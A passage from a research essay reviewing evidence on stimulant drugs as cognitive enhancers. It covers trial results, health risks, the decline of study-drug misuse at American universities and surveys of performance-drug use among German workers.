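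Ilieva and colleagues also tried to correct for publication bias, which arises because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The correction left the effect on inhibitory control at 0.20. It reduced the effect on memory shortly after learning from 0.20 to 0.12, and the effect on working memory from 0.13 to 0.06. Neither of the reduced effects is distinguishable from zero.

After the correction, the effect on memory an hour or more after learning fell from 0.45 to 0.26. The six largest results for this kind of memory all came from one laboratory, which gave low doses to men only, so the correction may be too severe if low doses work better. Roberts and colleagues found no clear sign of publication bias in their own data, but they had to leave out 22 papers that reported too little detail, and many of those had found no effect.

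Some researchers think that such figures understate what modafinil can do. According to a review covered in PsyPost's *Modafinil the smart drug leading the charge towards a future of neuroenhancement* (2015), healthy people do so well on simple tests without the drug that there is little room to improve. With this taken into account, modafinil's benefits looked stronger and covered more functions. The knapsack trial is evidence against this view. Its volunteers failed half the puzzles, so they had plenty of room to improve, and modafinil still did not help them. Roberts and colleagues also cite pooled results in which stimulants made no difference to planning or decision-making, which are closer to professional work than word lists are.

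Legal alternatives seem to work about as well as prescription stimulants. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot trial in men, found that methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning and caffeine improved sustained attention, while modafinil had no significant effect. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review, concluded that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training. A worker who gives up sleep to take a stimulant and work late may lose about as much cognitive benefit as the drug provides.

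### Tired users

Both meta-analyses excluded sleep-deprived people, who have more to gain. A review that Maslen and colleagues cite found clear evidence that modafinil improves memory and executive function (planning and self-control) in sleep-deprived people. In rested people, it found some gains, many null results and occasional impairments.

Modafinil's benefit does not last through a long stretch without sleep. *Modafinil and methylphenidate for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals* (2010), a systematic review by Repantis and colleagues, found that repeated doses of modafinil kept people awake but did not stop their performance from getting worse. These trials compare tired people on the drug with tired people on a placebo, so they are not evidence that a tired worker on modafinil would outperform a rested colleague who had taken no drug.

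The case for stimulants is strongest when work requires people to stay awake, as on a night shift or a long flight. In most office jobs, tiredness depends partly on how much work the employer expects, and a drug that makes long hours bearable may encourage the employer to expect more.

### Arousal and reward instead of attention

Recent brain imaging suggests that stimulants mainly make people more awake and the task more rewarding, although people usually say the drugs help them "focus". Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, used scans of 11,875 children aged 8 to 11 and checked the results in a separate drug trial. They measured functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.

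Stimulants changed connectivity in brain regions involved in action, in a way that resembled greater arousal. They also changed connectivity in regions that register what is important, in a way that resembled reward. They had no effect on the brain's standard attention networks. Stimulants also reversed the effects of sleeping less on the brain and behavior. Kay and colleagues infer that stimulants improve performance by raising vigilance and making a task seem more worthwhile.

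This fits the knapsack result well, since people who find a puzzle more rewarding will work on it longer without getting better at it. However, most of the imaging data come from children, and those taking stimulants presumably had a prescription, so the findings may not apply to healthy adults.

By contrast, the imaging study *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* found that methamphetamine, a related but stronger stimulant, changed both a network that predicts sustained attention and one that tracks arousal. The two networks share some connections, so part of the disagreement between the studies may come from which connections are labeled "attention".

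A drug that acts through arousal and reward should help most with work that is dull or comes at the end of a long day.

### A trial of honesty

Stimulants may also change behavior in ways users don't intend. In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) gave 151 healthy adults 30 mg of methylphenidate, 60 mg of atomoxetine (a non-stimulant ADHD drug) or a placebo. Each person then rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results, with an even chance of winning £1 on each roll. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but a group that reports far more than 50% wins must include some liars.

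The placebo group reported 61% wins. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, the group reported about 22% of its losing rolls as wins. The methylphenidate group reported 53.7% wins, so by the same calculation it misreported about 7% of its losing rolls (Kappes and colleagues give 6%). The atomoxetine group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

Better attention does not seem to explain the result. Methylphenidate shortened reaction times from 379 to 338 milliseconds, but people whose reactions sped up more were no more honest. Kappes and colleagues speculate that the drug made people more willing to put effort into acting on their values. They call for replication, which is needed because the comparison with placebo only just reached statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The only earlier study they found, of 22 boys with ADHD, had mixed results,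 including more cheating among boys who got the drug on the first day.

If the finding that methylphenidate reduces cheating holds up, it complicates the objection that enhancement is cheating, since people on the drug might cheat less in other ways. But it would be a poor reason to give anyone the drug. The experiment's stakes were a few pounds, and a person misreporting a die roll is under much less pressure than one padding a billing record to keep a job.

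### Why belief may be enough

The evidence so far suggests that stimulants give rested workers too small an advantage to justify the cost. An enhancement race could still start if workers believe the advantage is larger. Suppose both analysts believe that a user of the drug wins 70% of contests, when in fact it has no effect. Both take it, and each ends up with 25 instead of 30, the same loss as if the drug worked. Society may be worse off than if it did work, because no extra output offsets the cost.

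Workers who take a stimulant are unlikely to learn from experience whether it helps them compete. If a drug raised a worker's chance of winning a contest from 50% to 56%, the worker would need the results of more than 500 contests to detect the difference, and few people compete for more than a handful of promotions in a career. Someone who takes Adderall and gets the job will probably give the drug some of the credit.

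There is good evidence that stimulants do less for healthy adults than people expect. Roberts and colleagues note that users think the drugs are effective enhancers, but find that the evidence so far does not support this belief. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a stark gap between high expectations and actual effects, and attributes it partly to the media's use of phrases such as "miracle drug".

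People with ADHD often do better on stimulants, which may be another source of the belief that everyone else would too. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people with ADHD start with low levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, which the drugs raise, while healthy people start with higher levels and have less to gain. In some theories, too much of these chemicals is as bad as too little. According to Bowman and colleagues, even among patients, better scores on cognitive tests bring only mild benefits at school or work.

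The drugs may add to the overconfidence. Repantis and colleagues reported that sleep-deprived people on repeated doses of modafinil may have been too confident in their performance, which is worrying in a surgeon or anyone else whose mistakes are hard to reverse. In the honesty trial, methylphenidate made people feel more energetic. Ilieva and colleagues suggest that healthy users may take stimulants more for energy and motivation than for cognition. A user who feels alert and works an extra hour could easily conclude that the work was also better.

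However, the feeling is not always obvious. When Kappes and colleagues asked participants which capsule they had taken, 62% guessed wrong, which was no better than chance. Almost half thought they had taken the placebo. This makes it less likely that a single standard dose convinces people by its effects alone. Outside a trial, people know what they have taken, so their expectations have more influence.

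Competition driven by a false belief in stimulants should be easier to stop than competition driven by a real advantage, since publishing the trial results would in principle be enough. But an analyst who accepts the results may still worry that her rival knows something she doesn't, and because the drugs do have small effects, it is hard to tell her flatly that they are useless.

### Health costs

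In short trials, most healthy people tolerate these drugs well. Maslen and colleagues list the usual side effects of methylphenidate as a faster heartbeat, sometimes higher blood pressure, headaches, anxiety and insomnia, and those of modafinil as headaches, nausea, palpitations, restlessness and insomnia. In the honesty trial, one of the 50 people assigned to methylphenidate dropped out with nausea.

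Modafinil disturbs sleep especially in people who were rested when they took it, and they also have the least to gain from it. A user who then sleeps badly is tired the next day, when the drug helps more, so occasional use could become a habit even without craving.

Estimates of dependence on prescription stimulants vary with whom researchers count. Maslen and colleagues cite a nationwide survey in which almost 1 in 20 non-medical users met the criteria for dependence or abuse. Abrams (2026) reports in *ADHD medication misuse declines among U.S. adults, study finds* that prescription stimulants were the main problem in only 0.2% of 1.5 million admissions for drug and alcohol treatment, or about 3,000. Both figures can be right, because many people with a problem never enter treatment, and others may enter it for a different drug.

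Abrams's article is a press release about an evidence review that the US Food and Drug Administration commissioned. The review covers 64 studies and distinguishes young adults who occasionally swallow a stimulant pill to study or concentrate from a smaller group, typically over 30, who misuse stimulants on seven or more days a month and are more likely to snort, smoke or inject them. The risk of dependence is probably well below 1 in 20 for the occasional users and well above that for the frequent users.

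The serious harms are heart problems and psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves paranoia or hallucinations. High doses of amphetamine can cause psychosis, and Roberts and colleagues list hallucinations, paranoia, seizures and heart effects among the results of a methylphenidate overdose. Modafinil is less toxic, but European regulators advised doctors to stop prescribing it for shift-work sleep disorder and two other conditions because of rare but serious risks, including severe skin reactions, suicidal behavior, psychosis and heart problems.

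Trials in healthy people are too small to measure how often stimulants cause harms such as psychotic episodes. Even if none of the 1,409 participants in Ilieva and colleagues' meta-analysis had suffered one, the true risk could still have been as high as about 1 in 470. American poison centers recorded 33,239 incidents involving ADHD stimulants between 2012 and 2016, according to Abrams, but that count includes accidents and suicide attempts and does not give the risk per user.

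Researchers also choose participants who are unlikely to come to harm. Bowman and colleagues excluded anyone with high blood pressure, a heart condition, a history of psychiatric illness or a close relative who had died suddenly before age 50. Doctors can make similar checks before they prescribe a stimulant, and can then adjust the dose. Someone who gets pills from a friend has no such protection, and may combine them with other drugs. Abrams reports that 53% of adults who misused ADHD medication used alcohol at the same time. The review found no evidence that teenagers who take prescribed ADHD medication are more likely to develop a substance use disorder later, but this is only mildly reassuring about people who take stimulants without medical supervision.

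Researchers know least about the effects of taking stimulants for years, as workers in a lasting competition would. In 2014 Maslen and colleagues called long-term safety studies perhaps the most pressing task for neuroscientists in this field. Twelve years later, the evidence review found no long-term US studies of the health effects of misusing ADHD stimulants. It also could not determine whether occasional users become heavy users.

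## Study drugs at American universities

Prescription stimulants do little for rested, healthy adults in trials, but they became popular on American campuses. The longest record comes from Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey that recruits students in their last year of high school and questions a sample of them every two years until they are 30. *Monitoring the Future Longitudinal Panel Study Annual Report* (Patrick, Miech and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of people aged 19 to 30 who had taken a prescription stimulant without medical supervision in the past year rose from 3.8% in 1993 to 5.0% in 2008 and 7.8% in 2014. At ages 19 and 20, it nearly doubled from 6.1% in 2008 to 11.2% in 2014. These figures include people who took a single pill.

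An earlier wave of stimulant use was much larger. In 1981, 26.3% of people aged 19 and 20 had taken stimulants without medical supervision in the past year, and by 1991 only 4.9% had. Much of that use probably had nothing to do with studying, but the decline shows how quickly stimulant use can fall.

Estimates for single campuses vary too much to be useful, so the national surveys are a better guide to trends. *The rising use of cognitive enhancement drugs and predictors of use* (Tully, Bridge and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from 2% among Canadian medical students to 75.8% at one American institution. A federally commissioned review of 64 studies by Maglione, Batra and colleagues, published as a government report in 2025 and in a journal in 2026, has the same problem. Nearly half of the studies used college samples, according to epocrates' summary for doctors, *ADHD stimulant misuse drops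 sharply, but some heavy users remain* (2026). Many of those had low response rates or surveyed whoever was easiest to reach.

### Why people took them and where they got them

*Prevalence and Correlates of Prescription Stimulant Use, Misuse, Use Disorders, and Motivations* (Compton, Han and colleagues, 2018) estimated that 5.0 million American adults a year misused prescription stimulants in 2015 and 2016, most commonly for cognitive enhancement. According to Abrams, the federal review found that about 35% of misusers wanted to concentrate, 31% to stay alert or awake, and 16% to get high or counter the effects of other drugs. These categories don't show whether people felt they had to keep up with anyone, since a student who takes Adderall to finish an essay by morning may be thinking about the deadline and not about her classmates.

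Most misusers got their pills from friends or relatives with a prescription, often for free. The drug's cost in money is therefore lower than the cost of 5 assumed in the two-analyst game.

It also means that use should be higher wherever prescriptions are common, with or without competition. *Prescription Stimulant Medical Use, Nonmedical Use, and Substance Use Disorders* (McCabe, 2025) reports that the share of pupils who had misused stimulants in the past year ranged from zero at some American secondary schools to over 25% at others. A pupil's odds of misuse were 36% higher at schools where the most pupils took stimulants for ADHD than at schools where none did. Pupils at the schools with the most prescriptions may have copied their friends or known more people with spare pills.

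### Competition and grades

Some evidence suggests that stimulant misuse was higher at colleges with more competitive admissions. In *Non-medical use of prescription stimulants among US college students*, McCabe, Knight and colleagues (2005) analyzed a 2001 survey of almost 11,000 students at 119 colleges. About 4% had misused a stimulant in the past year, but the share reached 25% at some colleges. Misuse was higher at colleges with more competitive admissions, in the Northeast, in fraternities and sororities, and among students with lower grades. Tully and colleagues' review of later research also found more use in highly competitive courses and universities and among students with lower marks.

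The first pattern is only weak evidence that students are racing each other, because competitive colleges differ from others in many other ways, including how many students can afford a diagnosis. The second suggests that the typical user was trying to catch up rather than come top. Tully and colleagues also cite a study of graduate students in which stimulant misuse was associated with academic failure but not with feeling academic stress. If students were taking stimulants because they felt pressure from their peers, we would expect a stronger link between misuse and stress.

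The drugs do not seem to have raised grades. Arria, Caldeira and colleagues (2017), in *Do college students improve their grades by using prescription stimulants nonmedically?*, followed about 900 students without ADHD at a large public university. Those who took no stimulants in either of two years improved their grade averages slightly, while those who started taking them did not. Students whose work was already slipping may have been more likely to start, which could have hidden a small benefit from the drugs, but probably not a large one.

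### How far misuse has fallen

According to Abrams's press release on the federal review, about 3.7% of adults under 30 misused ADHD stimulants in 2023, down from 7.5% in 2016. These are the most quoted figures, but they come from different surveys. The summary of the government report, which the patient organization CHADD excerpts in its *Rapid Evidence Product*, reports them separately. The 7.5% is from the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a federal household survey, and covers all prescription stimulants at ages 18 to 25. The 3.7% is from Monitoring the Future and covers only Adderall and its generic equivalents at ages 19 to 30.

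| Survey | Ages | Drugs | Past-year misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Survey on Drug Use and Health | 18–25 | All prescription stimulants | 7.5% (2016), 3.1% (2023) |
| Monitoring the Future | 19–30 | Adderall and generics | 7.8% (2022), 3.7% (2023) |
| Monitoring the Future | 19–30 | All prescription stimulants | 7.0% (2016), 7.8% (2018), 5.4% (2022), 4.5% (2023), 3.9% (2025) |

The one-year halving of Adderall misuse looks doubtful. AHRQ's *Study Identifies Trends in Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder Medication Misuse* (2025), a statement from the agency that published the report, describes it as a fall in misuse of ADHD medications generally. But Monitoring the Future's 2022 figure for all prescription stimulants was 5.4%, lower than its figure for Adderall alone, and misuse of one stimulant can't be more common than misuse of all of them. The survey uses several versions of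 its questionnaire, so the two figures may come from different respondents. The longer series for all stimulants is smoother and probably more reliable. It shows misuse halving over seven years, from 2018 to 2025.

Both surveys have changed their methods. Monitoring the Future reworded its stimulant question in 2024 and 2025, though Patrick and colleagues found no significant difference between answers to the old and new versions. The federal survey was conducted face to face in 2016 and has also offered an online option since late 2020, which makes comparisons across those years risky. But the two surveys recorded similar declines. Between 2016 and 2023, misuse fell by 59% in the federal survey and by about 61% among both 19-to-20-year-olds and 21-to-22-year-olds in Monitoring the Future.

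Among adults aged 35 to 50, however, past-year misuse rose from 0.9% in 2008 to 3.0% in 2025. Abrams reports that 1.9% of all adults, or about 5 million people, misused stimulants in 2023, roughly the same number that Compton and colleagues estimated for 2015 and 2016. So the total number of adults who misuse stimulants may hardly have changed, even though misuse by students and recent graduates has more than halved.

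The fall may also be limited to the United States. Tully and colleagues surveyed 736 British students and university staff, who reported more use of every drug in the first year of the pandemic than in the year before. Modafinil use rose 42%. This is much weaker evidence than the American surveys, because the researchers recruited partly through social media and Reddit and asked people to remember what they had taken up to nearly three years earlier.

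### Why it fell

#### The shortage

A shortage of ADHD medication began in the United States in 2022. Epocrates attributes it to manufacturing problems, surging demand and tighter production quotas from the Drug Enforcement Administration. People with less medication have less to give away, so the shortage probably reduced misuse.

It can't be the main cause, because misuse among people aged 19 to 30 had already fallen from 7.8% in 2018 to 5.4% in 2022, about three-fifths of the decline to 2025. Doctors were also prescribing more stimulants to adults between 2016 and 2021, so misuse began to fall while pills were becoming easier to find.

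After 2022, Adderall misuse fell while Ritalin misuse held steady at 1.2%. This favors the shortage as an explanation, because a general loss of interest in study drugs should have reduced misuse of both. But it also casts some doubt on the idea that students felt compelled to take something. If they had, some of those who could no longer get Adderall would presumably have switched to Ritalin, and Ritalin misuse would have risen.

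#### A generation that never started

The clearest pattern in Monitoring the Future is a difference between generations. The same people take the survey every two years, so researchers can follow a group as it ages.

| Age | Aged 19–20 in 2014 | Aged 19–20 in 2018 | Aged 19–20 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 | 11.2% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 21–22 | 10.9% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| 23–24 | 11.4% | 5.0% | |
| 25–26 | 7.3% | 2.8% | |
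| 27–28 | 6.9% | | |
| 29–30 | 6.9% | | |

The samples at each age are small, and individual figures fluctuate. But people who were in college at the peak kept misusing stimulants at fairly high rates through their twenties, and most of those who came after them never began. By 2025 misuse was three times as common at ages 29 and 30 (5.0%) as at ages 19 and 20 (1.6%). CHADD's *Decrease in Misuse of Medications by Young Adults Follows Earlier Trend* similarly notes that today's young adults belong to a generation in which few high schools had a serious problem with stimulant misuse.

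It is less clear why the younger group lost interest. They may have become warier of pills in general. Misuse of prescription opioids, which are not study aids, fell from 9.2% of people aged 19 to 30 in 2010 to 1.3% in 2023. Philip Veliz, a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Nonmedical use of prescription ADHD drugs among teens has dropped*, attributes the drop in ADHD drug misuse to public health messages, prescribing practices and shortages. Fear of counterfeit pills containing fentanyl, a very potent opioid, may also have contributed. Young people's cannabis use rose over the same decade, so they have not turned against drugs altogether.

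#### AI doing the coursework

Chatbots came too late to explain most of the decline in study drug misuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by that year's survey misuse at ages 19 and 20 had already fallen by about four-fifths from its 2014 peak. Students who have a chatbot write their essays now plausibly have less reason to stay up all night on Adderall.

AI might explain some of the smaller decline since then. If so, misuse should have fallen more among students than among people of the same age who are not in college. In 2025 the rates were almost identical, at 3.1% for students and 3.2% for the others, but we would need earlier figures for each group to tell whether misuse fell more among students. Nobody seems to have asked students whether they replaced a stimulant with a chatbot.

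#### From borrowed pills to prescriptions

Someone who used to take other people's Adderall is no longer counted in the misuse figures once she has her own prescription and takes it as directed. A drop in those figures could therefore mean that enhancement has become legal rather than less common.

This explanation fits the data on teenagers poorly. The University of Michigan team found that the share of American pupils who had ever misused a stimulant fell from about 10% in 2005 to 6% in 2023, while the share who had ever taken one for ADHD was roughly 8% in both years. HealthDay's *Current medical use of Rx stimulants for ADHD up in teens*, which covers the same study of 259,623 pupils, gives a lower figure for misuse in 2023, 4.69%, and reports that current medical use rose modestly to a peak of 4.46% in 2022. If many pupils had switched from borrowed pills to prescriptions, the share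 ever prescribed them should have risen much more.

Where teenagers get the pills may have changed, however. McCabe reports that between 2009 and 2014 more than half of teenage misusers got pills free from a friend. By 2021–2022 only 21.1% did, and the most common source was their own leftover medication, at 40.0%.

The explanation is more convincing for adults. I.M. Matters (2025), a magazine for internists, reports on a study by Beth Han and colleagues that found the number of people receiving stimulants rose in every adult age group and for both sexes. Telehealth made it easier to start taking them. McCabe describes a study of about 8,200 patients in a large New England hospital system who first received stimulants for ADHD between March 2020 and August 2023. About half of them started at a remote appointment. Those patients were no more likely than the others to develop a substance use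 disorder overall, although 17 of them developed a disorder involving stimulants, compared with 2 of those who started in person. The study did not cover commercial telehealth companies, where one would most expect to find people seeking enhancement.

As with the rise in diagnoses, nobody knows how much of this growth comes from people seeking enhancement. A prescription doesn't rule out misuse. In Han and colleagues' study, 25.3% of adults aged 18 to 64 who used prescription stimulants reported misusing them, as did 36.8% of the women aged 18 to 25 who used them.

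I think prescriptions explain little of the fall among students, but it's unclear how much of the fall they explain among people in their later twenties.

### University rules

In 2011 Duke University expanded its definition of cheating to include the unauthorized use of prescription medication to improve academic performance. There seems to be no public record of Duke disciplining a student under the rule, which seems hard to enforce. Universities don't test students for drugs before exams, and a positive test wouldn't show that a student with a prescription had broken the rule.

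In the two-analyst game, a penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 7. If that chance is 1 in 100, the penalty must be more than 700, which is over ten times the value of the promotion. Federal law already made it a crime to share these pills, with much heavier penalties than a university can impose, and students shared them anyway.

The rule also depends on whether the student has a prescription. If two students take the same dose before the same exam, only the one without a prescription has cheated. A student who wants to comply can therefore either stop taking Adderall or get a diagnosis.

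National misuse kept rising for about three years after Duke changed its policy, then declined. It is now equally low among college students and young adults outside college, who have no honor code, so rules like Duke's probably had little to do with the decline.

### Who paid

Students paid little for pills that friends gave them, but they took on health and legal risks. The friends could also be prosecuted for supplying a controlled drug.

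The clearest harm from the stimulant shortage was to patients. Columbia Gorge News reports that in a federal survey from late 2023, 71.5% of adults who had taken prescription stimulants in the past year had trouble filling a prescription because the drug was scarce. Misuse was falling at the time, so it did not cause the shortage. But when the government caps production, a prescription for someone who only wants a competitive advantage leaves less for people with ADHD. Maglione and colleagues argue that policymakers who consider restricting supply have to weigh the reduction in misuse against this harm to patients.

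### What the decline means for a race

Unlike the two analysts, who both take the drug, most American students did not misuse stimulants. Even in 2014, almost nine in ten people aged 19 and 20 went the whole year without doing so, although the pills were often free and many people believed they worked. Most students must have thought the benefit too small or the risk too great. They may also not have seen themselves as competing, because at most colleges one student's A doesn't prevent another from getting one.

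The decline is even harder to reconcile with a runaway race, in which each new user adds to the pressure on everyone else. If that pressure comes mainly from what students believe their classmates are doing, it can also ease as fewer of their friends take stimulants. The American figures are consistent with this but don't prove it.

They also provide an early test of the idea that AI will push young people into enhancement by reducing the number of entry-level jobs. Stimulant misuse at ages 23 and 24 fell from 5.0% in 2022 to 3.3% in 2025, while young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was also falling. These figures show no surge in misuse, although the shortage and the growth in prescriptions may have hidden some increase in demand.

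A race could still develop in a smaller group without showing up in national averages, and there may have been one at colleges where a quarter of students misused stimulants. The rise among people aged 35 to 50 also deserves more attention than it gets, because they are competing for jobs and promotions instead of grades. Some of them probably just kept a habit from college, and the surveys can't separate them from those who started because of work.

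## Performance drugs among German employees

German surveys are more useful than American ones for studying drug use at work because researchers in Germany have asked large random samples of working adults whether they take prescription drugs to perform better.

### Doping at work in 2008 and 2014

The health insurer DAK-Gesundheit commissioned online surveys of working people aged 20 to 50 in 2008 and 2014. The share who had ever taken a prescription drug without medical need, to improve their mental performance or mood or to calm their nerves, rose from 4.7% to 6.7%. *DAK-Gesundheitsreport 2015* (Marschall, Nolting and colleagues, 2015) describes the second survey, which 5,017 people completed, 49% of those invited. The invitation mentioned only "personal wellbeing", so people with strong views about drugs had no special reason to take part or stay away.

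With more than 3,000 people in each survey, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise. But the "ever used" total counts anyone who took even one pill ten years earlier, and it combines drugs taken to improve mental performance with drugs taken for mood or nerves. Only the first use is clearly cognitive enhancement. In 2014, 3.3% had ever taken a drug to improve their mental performance and 4.7% had taken one for mood or nerves, with some overlap. In the 12 months before the survey, 1.5% had taken one for performance, 2.1% for mood or nerves, and 3.2% for either reason.

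Some respondents probably concealed their use. When Marschall and colleagues used a technique that hides individual answers, their estimate of the share who had ever used the drugs rose by about 80%, to 12.1%. If people concealed recent use to the same extent, the true past-year figures would be about 5.8% for either purpose and 2.7% for mental performance.

DAK (2015) announced that almost three million Germans had doped at work, or five million including hidden use. The Heilpraxisnet news report *Immer mehr Arbeitnehmer nehmen leistungssteigernde Medikamente* gives the number of workers as about 42 million, so DAK seems to have applied a rate for people aged 20 to 50 to workers of all ages. DAK estimated that only 1.9% of workers used performance drugs regularly, and its chairman said that doping at work was not yet a mass phenomenon.

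### How definitions change the figure

The largest German study is the ENHANCE panel, which surveyed adults online in 2019 and 2020 and again a year later. Its organizers recruited participants offline at random, so nobody could sign up out of interest in the subject. *Leistungssteigernde Mittel im Alltag und im Arbeitsleben* (Milin, Ebel and Schäfer, 2026), a review of drug use in everyday life and work, reports results for 22,101 adults in the first wave. *Effort–Reward Imbalance at Work and Prescription Drug Misuse* (Sattler and von dem Knesebeck, 2022) analyzes 11,197 employed people who answered both waves.

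| What counts | Who | Past-year use |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs for mental performance | Workers aged 20–50 (DAK, 2014) | 1.5% |
| Prescription drugs for mental performance, mood or nerves | Workers aged 20–50 (DAK, 2014) | 3.2% |
| Prescription drugs for mental performance | Workers (ENHANCE, second wave) | 2.6% |
| Prescription drugs for mental performance | All adults (ENHANCE, first wave) | 3.7% |
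| Prescription or illegal drugs for mental performance, including cannabis | All adults (ENHANCE, first wave) | 7.8% |
| Any of these, or caffeine or food supplements | All adults (ENHANCE, first wave) | 69.9% |

A journalist could report from the same survey that 4% or 70% of Germans enhance their cognition, depending on what they count as enhancement. Most of the difference is coffee and other caffeinated drinks, which 62.4% said they used to support their mental performance. The 3.7% figure also covers more than stimulants and other ADHD drugs, which people named less often than antidepressants, the most common answer, and beta blockers (heart drugs that also reduce trembling), the second most common.

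Surveys of volunteers give higher figures. Scientific American's *Use of “Smart Drugs” on the Rise* reports that, in the Global Drug Survey, the share of respondents who used stimulants to boost mental performance rose from 5% in 2015 to 14% in 2017 across 15 countries. Participants came to the survey largely through the media, and different people answered each time. The German sample shrank by almost two-thirds between the two years, so the rise may partly reflect a change in who responded. In 2015, 18.7% of the survey's American respondents said they had used prescription stimulants for enhancement in the past year, while the federal household survey estimated that 2.1% of American adults misused these drugs for any reason.

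*Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics* (Dietz, Soyka and Franke, 2016) reports on a poll advertised on the website of Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper. Of the readers who responded, 19% said they had at some time used prescription or illegal drugs for enhancement. People who had tried such drugs were probably more likely to click on the link, which would inflate the figure.

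In *The relevance of pharmacological neuroenhancement for stress and resilience* (2022), Darwig, Gaum and colleagues asked 152 occupational physicians in 2016 what share of the employees in their care regularly used prescription drugs for enhancement. The average guess was 10.9%, more than five times DAK's estimate of regular use. The physicians had no reason to hide anything, but Darwig and colleagues note that they may have been thinking of patients who needed treatment. The study also recruited through professional mailing lists and social media, which probably attracted physicians who had noticed the problem.

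### Which workers take them

DAK found that 8.5% of people in simple jobs had ever taken drugs for performance or mood, compared with 6.7% of skilled workers and 5.1% of the highly qualified, which doesn't fit the stereotype of the executive on Ritalin. Use was also higher among people in insecure jobs. Mood drugs probably account for most of the difference between skill levels, because graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to have taken drugs for mental performance (3.4% and 3.1%).

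Men were more likely than women to have taken drugs for performance in the past year (2.0% versus 0.9%), while women were slightly more likely to have taken them for mood or nerves. Women aged 40 to 50 were the most likely to have ever taken drugs for either purpose (8.4%).

In the ENHANCE panel, people with low incomes were more likely than others to have used prescription drugs for performance, and people with jobs were more likely than those still in education. Use was also much higher among people diagnosed with a mental illness. The survey excluded anything a doctor had advised for an illness, but some of these people were probably treating symptoms on their own initiative, which is hard to call enhancement.

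The workers most exposed to AI are in professional occupations, and their use of performance drugs does not appear unusually high. Darwig and colleagues cite a survey of doctors, programmers, advertising specialists and publicists in which 8.3% had ever used such drugs without medical need and 2.8% had done so in the past year. Among surgeons, *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement* found that 8.9% had ever used prescription or illegal drugs for enhancement and 3.0% had in the past year. Dietz and colleagues report that the figure for lifetime use rose to about 20% with a technique that protected individual answers. Surgeons who had used the drugs first did so at an average age of 24, so many probably began as medical students.

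### Effort, reward and overcommitment

Sattler and von dem Knesebeck tested whether bad working conditions lead to drug misuse. They used a standard theory of work stress, which holds that people suffer when they put more into a job than they get out of it.

In the first wave, employees rated from 1 to 4 how much they agreed with statements about their work. Three statements measured effort (for example, that their workload kept growing), and seven measured reward, which covered esteem, job security, and pay and promotion. Each person's effort-reward ratio is their average effort score divided by their average reward score. More than half of the employees had a ratio above 1, meaning they scored higher on effort than on reward.

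Four more statements measured overcommitment, a tendency to work excessively out of a need for approval. One was that people close to the respondent say she sacrifices too much for her job. A year later, employees reported how often they had taken prescription drugs to support their mental performance in the previous 12 months.

Neither effort nor reward predicted misuse overall, and nor did the ratio between them. Overcommitment did, after Sattler and von dem Knesebeck controlled for age, sex and earlier misuse. On their logarithmic scale of frequency, an extra point of overcommitment (measured on a four-point scale) is equivalent to about 3 people in every 100 going from no misuse to one or two occasions a year, or about 1 in 100 going from none to 40 or more. The effect is notable because only 2.6% misuse the drugs at all. But overcommitment accounts for less than 1% of the variation between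 people, so an employer could not use it to identify likely users. Earlier misuse was a much better predictor.

Effort made a difference only in combination with overcommitment. Greater effort went with more misuse among people who scored above an estimated 2.75 or so for overcommitment, and with less among those below. The average score was 2.35, so for most employees a heavier workload went with slightly less misuse. Sattler and von dem Knesebeck suggest that people who are less attached to their work don't think the drugs are worth the side effects and the trouble of getting them.

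Measuring working conditions a year before drug use makes it less likely that the drugs caused the conditions, but it doesn't prove that overcommitment causes misuse, because an anxious or ambitious person might be prone to both. The analysis did not control for income or occupation, and it covered only one year. More than a third of the people invited to the second wave did not complete it, and heavy users may have been among them.

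The study is also only a weak test of competitive pressure, partly because it included no questions about rivals. If fear of losing a job leads people to misuse drugs, employees with low job security should have misused them more. But the reward score combines job security with esteem, pay and promotion, which could have hidden an effect of insecurity alone.

Sattler and von dem Knesebeck extrapolate from the 2.6% to about 1.8 million people in Germany's working population, of whom about 400,000 misused the drugs frequently. These numbers look too high, because 1.8 million is 2.6% of about 69 million, which is roughly the number of adults in Germany, including pensioners. Among 42 million workers, 2.6% is about 1.1 million, of whom about 250,000 took the drugs 40 times or more in the year.

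### Does it spread between colleagues?

An enhancement race requires one person's drug use to make others more likely to start. Sattler and von dem Knesebeck think this can happen at work, because colleagues who learn of someone's use may feel they have to keep up. They cite three studies in support, two about students and one about what workers think others do and approve of.

Some research on social influence uses hypothetical scenarios. In *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs*, Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues (2014) varied the drug's properties and the social environment across scenarios, and measured how willing people were to take the drug. The advantage of this method is that researchers decide which scenario each person reads. If people who read that their peers take the drug are more willing to take it themselves, the difference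 can't be due to their having chosen like-minded friends.

However, willingness to take a drug is a poor guide to actual use. In the ENHANCE panel, 40.5% of adults were at least half inclined to take a prescription drug for some purpose such as better concentration, and 7.7% said they would "absolutely" do so, but only 3.7% had taken one for performance in the past year. Expressing willingness in a survey also doesn't require paying for the drug or asking a doctor for it.

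Observed behavior doesn't by itself show whether colleagues influence each other's drug use. If employees who take performance drugs are more likely to have colleagues who do, the cause may be influence, or they may work the same night shifts or share a doctor who is willing to prescribe the drugs. People who take drugs may also assume that others do. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow whole teams over time, preferably teams whose members were randomly assigned, as in some hospital rotations. The German surveys sampled individuals from across the country, so they can't distinguish between them.

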